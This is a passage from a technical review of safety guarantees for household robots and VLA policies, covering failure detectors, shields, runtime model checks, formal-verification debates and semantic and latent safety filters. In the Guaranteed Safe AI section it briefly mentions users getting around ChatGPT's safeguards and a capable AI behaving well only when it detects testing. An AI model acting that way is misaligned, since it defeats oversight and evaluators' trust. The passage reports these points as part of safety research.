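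A larger allowance also means more missed failures, and data from the old home can't show how large the shift in a new one will be. Recalibrating is often more practical, although the threshold has no guarantee while the robot collects new data. A robot that makes 20 trips a day needs about five days to collect 99 successful runs with a new policy, compared with the centuries it would need to show a failure rate of one in a million.

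### Failure detectors for VLA robots

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads the internal activity of a VLA model. The detector is a small network that turns the output of the model's last layer into a failure score, adding less than a millisecond per step. The researchers trained it on runs labelled only as successes or failures. To test it on a real robot arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and kept three of them out of the training data.

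Given one failed and one successful run, the detector gave the failed run the higher score 87% of the time on tasks it had been trained on, but only 64% on new ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. In simulation, the figure for new tasks was about 78%. The researchers calibrated the alarm on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, so the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes was doubtful. On three of the five benchmarks, the false alarm rate exceeded the limit that the method was supposed to guarantee.

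In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the same kind of detector for changed conditions. They added objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, had the robot try again, and used these runs to train and calibrate the detector. Tests on a real arm included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score averaged over nine alarm settings. This score is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. π₀, π₀-FAST and OpenVLA are VLA models.

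| Test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π₀ | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real arm, π₀ | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, π₀-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With π₀ on the real arm, both detectors had lower F1 scores than an alarm that always sounds. The comparison is a little unfair, because more than half of those runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a detector correctly stays silent. Still, at the setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, SAFECAST's F1 score of 0.30 implies that it caught only about one failure in five. SAFE caught about one in ten.

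More variety in the training data didn't always help. Pooling all the changes Rajaprakash and colleagues tried, including different lighting and table textures, generally worked worse than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't restore exchangeability and may fail on changes unlike those they prepared for.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped the cup at the end. The paper's detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one, and to make the score jump when the failure begins. It was tested on a real robot arm with eight tasks and measured by balanced accuracy, the average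 of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. Its balanced accuracy was between 91% and 97%. On new tasks it scored 91% and 97%, while the better version of SAFE scored 80% and 88%.

These are the best results of the three, but the tests were small and easier than SAFECAST's. Each test on a new task had 40 runs, of which perhaps 15 were failures. If a detector catches all 15 failures, we can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 82% of failures in general. The alarm settings also allowed false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs. At those rates, a household robot that makes 20 successful trips a day would stop unnecessarily on three to five of them.

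Stricter settings don't fully solve this problem when failures are rare. Suppose one trip in 1,000 ends in a spill, and a detector catches 90% of spills with 5% false alarms. Over 1,000 trips, it would give about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The family would probably start ignoring it. All three detectors also learn from whether the robot finished its task, so a trip counts as a success if the robot delivers the tea but runs over the dog's tail.

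### What a warning is good for

In simulation, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the failure began, by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. On a 30-second run, that would be 0.6 to 2.4 seconds. The braking robot described earlier needs 0.75 seconds to stop from 0.65 m/s, so it could stop in time over most of that range, but a person would hardly have time to take over.

How early an alarm is depends on when the failure is considered to have begun. *SAFE* reports that its detector often gave warning before a human annotator saw a failure, and that with one VLA model it predicted 40% of failures after the first step. Park and colleagues found that the same version of SAFE was late in three of four comparisons, once by 27% of the run. The results may differ partly because the annotators for *SAFE* marked a failure only after a robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed its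 grip several times, while Park and colleagues had a language model mark the earliest mistake that couldn't be undone.

An early alarm is useful only if the robot can do something about the problem. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by saving the state of a run at regular points and trying an intervention from each. The last point from which the robot can still recover with that intervention is the "recoverability horizon", and any later alarm is too late for it. According to *Body and Soul* (2026), the *RESCUE* experiments show that alarms can come too late or lead to unnecessary interventions. *Body and Soul* also cites a 2026 study by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a VLA model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success rate.

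Interventions work better when the robot can identify what has gone wrong. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the camera images change as they should when the robot moves. When a foreign pattern covered part of the image in simulation, the system reconstructed the hidden part, and the success rate rose from 49% to 90%. When the camera kept sending the same image, reconstruction was impossible, and the system stopped the robot safely in every trial. But Yu and colleagues designed the system for four specific disturbances, which do not include mistakes such as picking up the wrong cup.

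The failure score can also help choose actions before anything has gone wrong. Park and colleagues had π₀ propose several actions at each decision and carried out the one with the lowest score, which raised its success rate in simulation from 83.4% to 87.4%. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a network to predict what a proposed action will lead to and how risky that would be.

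## Does a proof about a model hold in a world that differs from it?

The proofs behind shields, fallback controllers and certificates show that a robot is safe if the model and the specification are right. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that if engineers prove a model of a bouncing ball is safe, renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" does not make any car safer. That mismatch is obvious, but errors in a model of a living room can be harder to notice.

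### Wrong physics, wrong perception, missing requirements

The proof for the robot that brakes for a chair assumes that it can slow down at 1 m/s². On a wet floor, it may manage only 0.5 m/s². From 0.65 m/s, it then needs 0.49 metres to stop instead of 0.28. If the chair is 0.3 metres away, the robot hits it at about 0.43 m/s, although every step of the proof is correct.

A model can also describe the physics correctly but receive the wrong state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system classifies the sleeping dog as a rug, the shield lets the robot drive over the dog, because the model permits driving over rugs.

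Finally, the robot can cause harm even when everything happens as the model predicts, if the specification doesn't forbid that harm. If the rules cover only spills and collisions, the robot can set the hot tea on a low table within a toddler's reach without breaking any of them.

These errors differ in how easily the robot can detect them. It can measure that it slows down less than predicted on the wet floor. It may detect that it mistook a dog for a rug only when the dog gets up. It can't detect the missing rule about toddlers from its measurements, because all its predictions come true.

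### Events that never occurred in the data

More data can correct a wrong probability, but data alone can't show that an event is impossible. Suppose the robot has crossed the rug 10,000 times without catching a wheel. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a catch is about 0.03% per crossing. More such crossings lower this limit but never bring it to zero. If a shield has to use 0.03% as the risk at every step, the worst-case risk for a 1,000-step trip is about 26%, even if no step has ever gone wrong.

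Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, p_min. Engineers add up the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the results they have observed. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, any other result would have a probability below p_min, so the model can leave it out. For example, if all N crossings went smoothly, the lower end of the 95% interval for a smooth crossing is 0.025^(1/N). With a p_min of 1%, 368 smooth crossings are enough to rule out anything else. With a p_min of 0.1%, it takes about 3,700.

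The conclusion can fail if the assumed minimum probability is too high. If a wheel catches on one crossing in 10,000, there is a 96% chance that it won't catch in 368 crossings, and the model will then assign zero probability to a real danger. Engineers may have good grounds for a minimum probability if they understand the mechanism, as with a motor that fails in known ways. They rarely have such grounds in an open-ended environment, where the next event may involve a state that isn't in the model.

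### Situations that look alike

Better perception would help with the dog, but Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any gate. Suppose the robot wants to drive past the sofa at full speed, which is safe if the floor behind it is empty and unsafe if the dog is lying there. Three numbers matter:

- α limits the chance that the gate allows an unsafe action when the dog is there.
- β limits the chance that the gate refuses to let the robot pass when the floor is empty.
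- δ measures how well the robot's observations distinguish the two situations. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any observable event, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the robot can always tell them apart.

The paper's Theorem 2 states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof is short. When the floor is empty, the gate lets the robot pass with probability at least 1 − β. Its decision depends only on the observations (and any built-in randomness), so the dog's presence can lower this probability by at most δ. The gate therefore lets the robot speed past the dog with probability at least 1 − β − δ. That probability can't be more than α, so 1 − β − δ ≤ α.

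Suppose the camera misses a dog 20% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The report "no dog" then has probability 1 if the floor is empty and 0.2 if the dog is there, so δ is 0.8. If the engineers want α to be at most 1%, the theorem requires β to be at least 19%.

With this camera, the real cost is much higher. To keep α at 1%, the gate can act on only one "no dog" report in 20, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. It therefore refuses 95% of the time when the floor is empty. More looks help if their errors are independent:

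| Evidence | δ | Minimum refusal rate by the theorem | Refusal rate of the best gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, because the sofa hides the floor | 0 | 99% | 99% |
| one look | 0.8 | 19% | 95% |
| two independent looks | 0.96 | 3% | 75% |
| three independent looks | 0.992 | 0% | 0% |

If a sofa hides a dog from a robot's camera, looking ten times from the same spot is no better than looking once. The robot can move to a better spot, but if the room looks the same with or without the dog from everywhere the robot can safely go, no strategy for gathering evidence will help.

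The theorem limits the error rate on trips when the dog is there, not the rate over all trips. If the dog lies behind the sofa on 5% of trips, a gate that relies on a single look makes this mistake on only 1% of all trips. Some engineers might accept that, but the figure no longer holds if the dog starts sleeping there every day.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without resolving the ambiguity. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by having the family close a door so that the dog can't get behind the sofa. The robot can choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as passing very slowly. If there is no such action, the fallback controller takes over.

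### Checking the model against reality

A robot can at least check whether its model's predictions come true. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a check from the verified model. Its example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the level x at least every ε seconds and sets the flow f to between −1 and 1 litre per second. The paper proves that the level never exceeds the maximum m if the controller always chooses a flow of at most (m − x)/ε.

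ModelPlex turns the model into a test that compares one measurement, x₀, with the next, x₁, taken t seconds later:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε
- x₁ = x₀ + f · t
- x₀ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The first condition fails if the controller chooses a flow that the proof doesn't cover. The second fails if the water level isn't what the model predicts, perhaps because a valve leaks. In practice, this condition has to allow for small errors. The last fails if the controller runs late. A theorem prover derives the test and proves that whenever a step passes, the model could have produced that step. This takes a lot of computation, but it happens in advance, so the running system only has to do simple arithmetic.

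For the braking robot, the model predicts that 0.1 seconds of braking lowers the speed by 0.1 m/s. On the wet floor, the speed falls by only 0.05 m/s in that time, so the test fails almost at once. But by then the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and it still hits the chair.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a second test, which runs before each action takes effect. It checks whether the next state would be safe even if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the robot allows for braking as weak as 0.5 m/s², its speed limit at 0.3 metres from the chair falls from 0.68 to 0.50 m/s, and it can also stop in time on the wet floor. Mitsch and Platzer note that no safety guarantee would be possible without a limit on how far reality can differ from the model.

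*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends this approach to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. Even so, tests of this kind are best at detecting wrong physics. If a robot mistakes a sleeping dog for a rug, its measurements will match its model until it is too late, because both lie still. The measurements will also match the model when the robot puts hot tea next to a toddler, so the test will not flag the danger.

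### What protects the robot after a failed check

When a ModelPlex test fails, the system switches to a fallback action from the verified model. This fallback is provably safe only if reality stays within the stated distance of that model, and is otherwise a best effort.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), made a different choice for learning agents. In their method, called justified speculative control, each step works as follows:

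1. A test checks whether the model explains what happened in the last step.
2. If it does, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers.
3. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods" (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proves that if the model is accurate, an agent limited to the actions the model shows to be safe never reaches an unsafe state, even while it is learning. When the model turns out to be wrong, the agent is allowed other actions too, because the ones on the safe list may then be no safer than the rest.

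Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation where one car follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The agent with the proof never crashed, while an ordinary learning agent crashed from 10,492 of them. But the agent with the proof had mostly learned to hang back, and it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states.

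They then added a 5% chance of a sudden change in the distance between the cars, which the model didn't include. The agent with the proof now crashed from 5 starting states, and the ordinary agent from 10,561. In another version, the agent earned a reward for getting back to conditions that the model describes. When the chance of a sudden change was 50%, the reward reduced crashes from 41 to 34. These results are encouraging, but no theorem covers them, and after a failed check the agent is protected only by what it has learned.

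That may be enough for a simulated car, but a robot among people should probably switch to a fallback that assumes as little as possible, such as braking from a low speed, which works on almost any floor. A robot left free to choose any action could accelerate towards a dog.

Later research tries to keep a proof valid when the first model turns out to be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) works with several candidate models. The household robot could have one model for dry floors and one for wet floors, and take only actions that are safe in both until its measurements rule one out. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which builds on justified speculative control, uses proofs with unknown quantities, such as friction, that the agent can estimate as it runs. Engineers no longer have to pick the right model in advance, but they still have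 to include it among the possibilities, so the proofs don't cover hazards nobody anticipated, such as a toddler on a scooter.

### Can general AI systems have guarantees?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this approach to AI systems of all kinds. Each system would come with a world model that predicts the effects of its outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

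Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof would cover inputs that no tester tried. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

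Critics object that a proof covers only symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped it land. This could rule out certain design errors, but it couldn't prove that the rover would land safely. Bridge engineers also work without such a proof, estimating loads and leaving a margin.

The critics' other main argument is that some of the necessary models are far beyond what anyone can build today. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of how it affects the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the science that such proofs require "wildly past the state of the art".

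Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete or certain. It can allow for a whole range of human behaviour, as the braking robot does when it assumes only that a person walks no faster than a certain speed. It can also include a chance that the model itself is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

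(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a robot makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability that it gets through an hour safely is below 3%. A useful guarantee needs a far smaller ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish one for events nobody has thought of.

They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough for planning, and that people can then build accurate world models too. This is a good answer to the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle. But a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

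The most general reply from proponents of model-based proofs is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can examine explicit assumptions and monitor them, as ModelPlex does, but the assumptions may still be false.

Supporters of formal methods also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and since 2024 AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. This makes the verifier a smaller obstacle, but the world model and the specification remain difficult. The case for proofs is strongest for software, where the model can describe the program exactly. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

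The British research agency ARIA, which employed Dalrymple at the time of the 2024 paper, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. An ARIA grant also funds Hamel-De le Court, whose robust shield combines all three parts of the proposal, though so far only for small, finite models.

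## Why are homes hard to give guarantees for?

In a home, almost any object can affect any other, which makes it hard to write the kind of model a proof needs. Suppose someone asks the household robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot can plan a path that keeps its arm away from the pitcher and still drag the pitcher to the floor by the cord, breaking it. A correct proof that the arm avoids collisions would not rule this out.

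The example comes from Tsai and colleagues, who set two requirements that must hold throughout an errand. The first, protection validity, is that the constraints the robot is enforcing are still the right ones. The second, protection viability, is that the robot still has a way to satisfy them. "Keep the arm 10 centimetres from the pitcher" stops being the right constraint once the cord is caught. If the robot detects the cord only when the pitcher is already tipping, it may have the right constraint but no action that satisfies it.

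### Context, history and recovery

A robot's protection can fail when the robot misreads the context. It may miss a relationship, such as the caught cord, or a property that its sensors don't measure. A hot glass can look exactly like a cold one, so a gate that relies only on a camera can't reliably block the hot glasses and allow the cold ones. A heat sensor would solve that problem. For the cord, Tsai and colleagues suggest that the robot look from another angle and, if it still can't tell whether the cord is caught, ask the user or leave the lamp alone.

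What a robot must avoid can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list the cleaning as done, but the cloth could still have paint on it. Tsai and colleagues propose that the robot store each restriction together with the object it concerns and the evidence needed to lift it. The robot would then not use the cloth on the chair until it had checked that same cloth for paint.

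People in the home can also lift restrictions, but not everyone should be able to. If the owner has closed a room to the robot, a guest shouldn't be able to reopen it by asking the robot to fetch something from inside. Current VLA models generally receive tasks as text, with no protected way to mark who is allowed to change a safety rule.

Finally, the robot may have no safe response available. Even stopping may not be safe, since a sudden stop can make a robot spill a drink, drop a load or lose its balance. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a Franka arm, a common research robot, carrying water. With a controller that did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and some spilled. With one that did, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop, but the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 14 centimetres in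 the extra 0.14 seconds, so the gentler stop has to begin earlier.

Tsai and colleagues want evaluators to count it as a good outcome when a robot gives up on delivering tea but puts the hot cup down somewhere safe. Their household scenarios are thought experiments, but other researchers have built parts of what they ask for.

### Turning meaning into motion limits

A safety filter can enforce "stay out of this region", but not "water is bad for laptops". Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter for a Franka arm that translates the second kind of statement into the first:

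1. The system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 camera images and labels the objects in it.
2. It asks a language model, GPT-4o, about the object in the gripper and each object in the scene. Is it dangerous to hold one above the other? Should the arm be cautious nearby? May it rotate what it is holding?
3. For "not above the laptop", it fits smooth shapes around the laptop and stretches them upwards beyond the arm's reach.
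4. A barrier-function filter, running 45 times a second, keeps the gripper out of those shapes.

"Caution" changes how fast the arm may approach a boundary. In one test, the researchers replaced the limit h² with h²/4, so the arm could approach only a quarter as fast. The arm is allowed to pass over the laptop and turn freely when it holds a dry sponge, but not to do either when it holds a cup of water.

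People steered the arm by remote control, five times for each combination of object and scene. The table gives the average share of time steps at which the arm broke a rule:

| Object and scene | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |

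The zeros mean that the arm obeyed the rules the system had generated. If GPT-4o had not generated a rule for some danger, the arm could have caused harm without breaking any rule. In a separate test on more than 50 known rules, GPT-4o produced 78% of them when asked for the whole list and 99% when asked about one pair at a time. But 40% of the rules it produced pair by pair weren't on the list, so a robot would often be careful for no reason. Brunke and colleagues had also adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o was accurate enough, so it may do worse in an unfamiliar home.

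The rule against tilting is weaker than the others because the filter penalises rotation instead of forbidding it. The barrier-function guarantee therefore doesn't cover the most obvious way to spill water. The map is also valid only if nothing moves except what the robot is carrying.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that doesn't need a map made in advance. As the robot moves, a vision-language model uses camera images to describe safe and unsafe regions with four operators (on, near, around and between). In a corridor it might produce "safe: on the floor; unsafe: around the wet-floor sign". A second network finds the floor and the sign in the image, and a depth camera places them on a grid of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.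 The distance to the edge of the safe area serves as the barrier function.

CORE succeeded in 95% of 60 simulated runs in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. A version that had the right rules from the start reached 98%, and a version that wrote its rules before seeing the place reached 55%. An ordinary collision filter reached 50%, because it allowed every safe task and prevented none of the unsafe ones. For example, it would let the robot drive between traffic cones that close off an area, since there is nothing between them to hit.

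CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 laboratory trials on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. One failure came from an overcautious rule, and the other three came from missed objects or misplaced boundaries. The robot never crossed a correctly placed boundary, so the part of the system with the strongest mathematics did not fail. But only 15 of the trials pushed the robot toward something unsafe, and CORE failed 2 of them. With so few trials, the true failure rate in such trials could be from about 2% to 40%.

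CORE's guarantee depends on how many looks the robot gets at a hazard before reaching it. The vision-language model, Gemma 3 27B, takes 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 metres in that time. On 100 test images, the model got 85% of the unsafe regions right. At that rate, two independent looks would both miss a hazard about 2% of the time, but a sign that is hard to recognise once is probably hard to recognise again. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume a lower detection rate and reserve a third of the permitted risk for scenes that the model always gets wrong. If the assumed rate is right, at least 90% of runs stay safe. A household robot making 20 trips a day could have two unsafe trips a day and still meet that guarantee.

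The guarantee also requires that the robot never discovers it is already in an unsafe place. CORE's model of motion assumes the robot can stand still at any moment, so a permitted action always exists. That assumption seems reasonable for a slow robot with an empty gripper, but not for one carrying a full cup.

### Rules written from accidents

Both systems rely on a general-purpose model to recognise what is dangerous. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to improve such judgements in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* by giving the model a "constitution", a set of written rules that other models generated from examples.

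The first set of examples started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules against the bad instructions. The contexts matter because "grasp the chainsaw" may be a fine instruction for a demolition robot but a terrible one for a robot butler. A second set of examples came from hospital injury reports.

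The resulting collection, ASIMOV, has about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of the examples. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time. Automatic revision raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. People can read and correct these rules, which is an advantage over a safety judgement hidden inside a network. But even with the best constitution, the model's judgements differed from people's in about one case in six, and the score covers only situations described in words and pictures. It does not test rules that have been turned into limits on motion.

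### Learning the safe set from images

Some harms are difficult to express as a region to avoid. For instance, whether a stack of plates will topple depends on how the robot's arm pushes it. A latent safety filter learns such limits from camera images. Its world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change them. A second network uses runs predicted by the world model to learn V, the smallest safety margin the robot can still maintain. The filter replaces any action that would make V too low.

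*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compared such a filter with a conventional grid calculation for a car avoiding one obstacle. No such calculation is available for toppling plates, so the filter can't be checked against one where it would be most useful. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a certificate for the latent state doesn't automatically certify the real system. For example, if the compression loses the steam above a cup, hot tea and cold tea have the same latent state and therefore the same V.

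A filter may also be confidently wrong about scenes unlike its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat high uncertainty in the world model as something to avoid, like a collision. They set the threshold by conformal prediction and tested the filter on a Franka arm. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead corrects the filter during use. It compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next image and uses the differences to set a range around later predictions. The filter then uses the lowest V in that range. Both methods make the robot more careful in unfamiliar scenes, and a home robot could spend much of its day in such scenes.

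Most latent filters enforce one fixed rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter to take its rule as text, such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter uses the image and language encoder of π0.5, a VLA model. When the policy's action looks unsafe, the filter samples alternatives and picks the closest one that passes.

They tested the filter in simulation with a controller that ignored the rule. When the arm moved a block past obstacles, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. When the arm wiped a table, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. Using a separate filter for each obstacle led to fewer collisions when wiping (58%) but more when moving the block (56%).

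The filter did respond to the text. In a further test of the block task, the controller steered the arm towards an object. The arm touched the object in 26% of runs when the rule named it and in 74% when the rule didn't. With objects the filter hadn't been trained on, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones. Tabbara and colleagues offer no guarantee that the filter enforces the text.

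The researchers had hoped to use vision-language models to label failures in the training data, but they used distances from the simulator instead. They showed 11 models 250 scenes in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it hadn't. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of the failures, although it classified 95% of the other scenes correctly. Each query showed a single moment, which may not reveal that an object has moved.

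### Filters for VLA policies

Most filters around VLA policies aim only to keep the arm from hitting things. Researchers often test them on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with an added obstacle that the robot shouldn't disturb. Without a filter, the VLA policy π0.5 usually disturbs the obstacle.

Many filters use a vision-language model to identify the obstacle once, at the start, because running it at every step would take too long. This fails when the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a faster source of information in one of π0.5's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on. This head usually singles out the object the arm is about to reach for. The paper's filter, KNOWS, treats every other object as an obstacle and tracks them all. This takes 49 milliseconds per step, just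 within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

The table shows their results averaged over four groups of tasks. A safe success is a task completed without a collision. The filter in the middle row received the obstacle's exact position at the start but no updates.

| | Collisions, still obstacle | Safe successes | Collisions, moving obstacle | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
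| obstacle located once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

The KNOWS filter depends on the policy it is supposed to guard. If that policy, π0.5, reaches for the wrong cup, the filter may treat that cup as the target and stop protecting it. Retraining could also change what the attention head responds to, so developers of a robot that keeps learning would have to check the head after every update. KNOWS also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still knock over a vase.

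*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that covers more of the arm, with five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter doesn't use the policy's internals. It fits another ellipsoid around the hazard and moves it by tracking points in the camera image. With still obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered collisions from 31% to 25%. Over six conditions, five with a moving hazard, the full filter lowered collisions from 66% to 27% and raised safe successes from 29% to 50%. These collision figures count any disturbance of more than a millimetre. The arm itself touched the hazard in 54% of runs without the filter and 13% with it.

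In physical tests, a small robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm finished its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the filter guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had given the hazard a plausible but incorrect name.

When no command satisfies the constraints, KNOWS stops the arm, which may be wrong if the arm is holding a full cup. The multi-link filter instead carries out the policy's original command, so it gives no protection in those cases.

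### Detecting danger is easier than choosing a safe action

A VLA policy can produce many different actions for the same scene, so a filter could sample several and pick a safe one. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, investigated how good a world model has to be for this. The study began with the best possible world model for a simulated robot, an exact copy of the simulator:

1. The policy proposes ten actions, enough for half a second, and the filter simulates them.
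2. If they break no rule, the robot carries out the first five and the policy proposes again.
3. If they do break a rule, the filter simulates 15 more proposals and picks the one with the fewest violations.
4. If all 16 are unsafe, the filter also tries two fallback motions, which lift the gripper by about 2 centimetres, and uses one if it causes fewer violations.

The arm committed a violation if it pushed an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres, made contact with a force above 200 newtons, hit itself, or tilted a carried object too far. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks, the filter raised the share of π0.5's runs without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%. The success rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of runs both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%. Safety improved in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark.

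Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned critics, networks that predict whether a proposal will break a rule. The usual measure of such a network is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe example a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect critic gets 1. The critics scored up to 0.864 when Bolla pooled proposals from all scenes. When ranking the 16 proposals for a single scene, the five critics that received the proposals as input scored between 0.551 and 0.560.

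Both figures can be true at once. Suppose 12 of 16 proposals are unsafe at a crowded shelf, and 1 of 16 is unsafe at a nearly empty table. A critic gives every proposal a danger score of 0.75 at the shelf and 0.06 at the table. These scores don't distinguish between proposals in the same place, but the critic's pooled AUROC is 0.86 because most of the unsafe proposals are at the shelf. Bolla's experiment included a critic of this kind, which received the scene but not the proposal. Its pooled AUROC was 0.864, as high as any other critic's.

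A high pooled AUROC may be good enough for an alarm, but a filter that chooses between actions needs to tell safe ones from unsafe ones in the same situation. When the first proposal was unsafe and at least one of the 16 proposals was safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. Cosmos Policy, which generates video, had a median error of 6.5 millimetres when predicting the final positions of disturbed objects, compared with 5.8 millimetres for predicting that nothing would move.

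Even the exact simulator needs accurate starting positions. A median position error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, and 34% on LIBERO-10. The median can also be misleading. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 millimetres for unrelated objects, but one estimate in ten was off by 3.4 millimetres or more, and it was much less accurate for the objects the robot was handling. Its errors removed more of the safety gain than artificial errors with about the same median. The multi-link filter located stationary hazards with a median error of about 21 millimetres, which is tolerable for a filter that keeps a wide distance but not for one that chooses between nearly identical motions.

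Sampling more proposals doesn't solve the problem either. In 43% of cases where π0.5's first proposal on LIBERO-Spatial was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe. In a group of decisions where all 16 proposals were unsafe, holding the arm still resolved only 66%.

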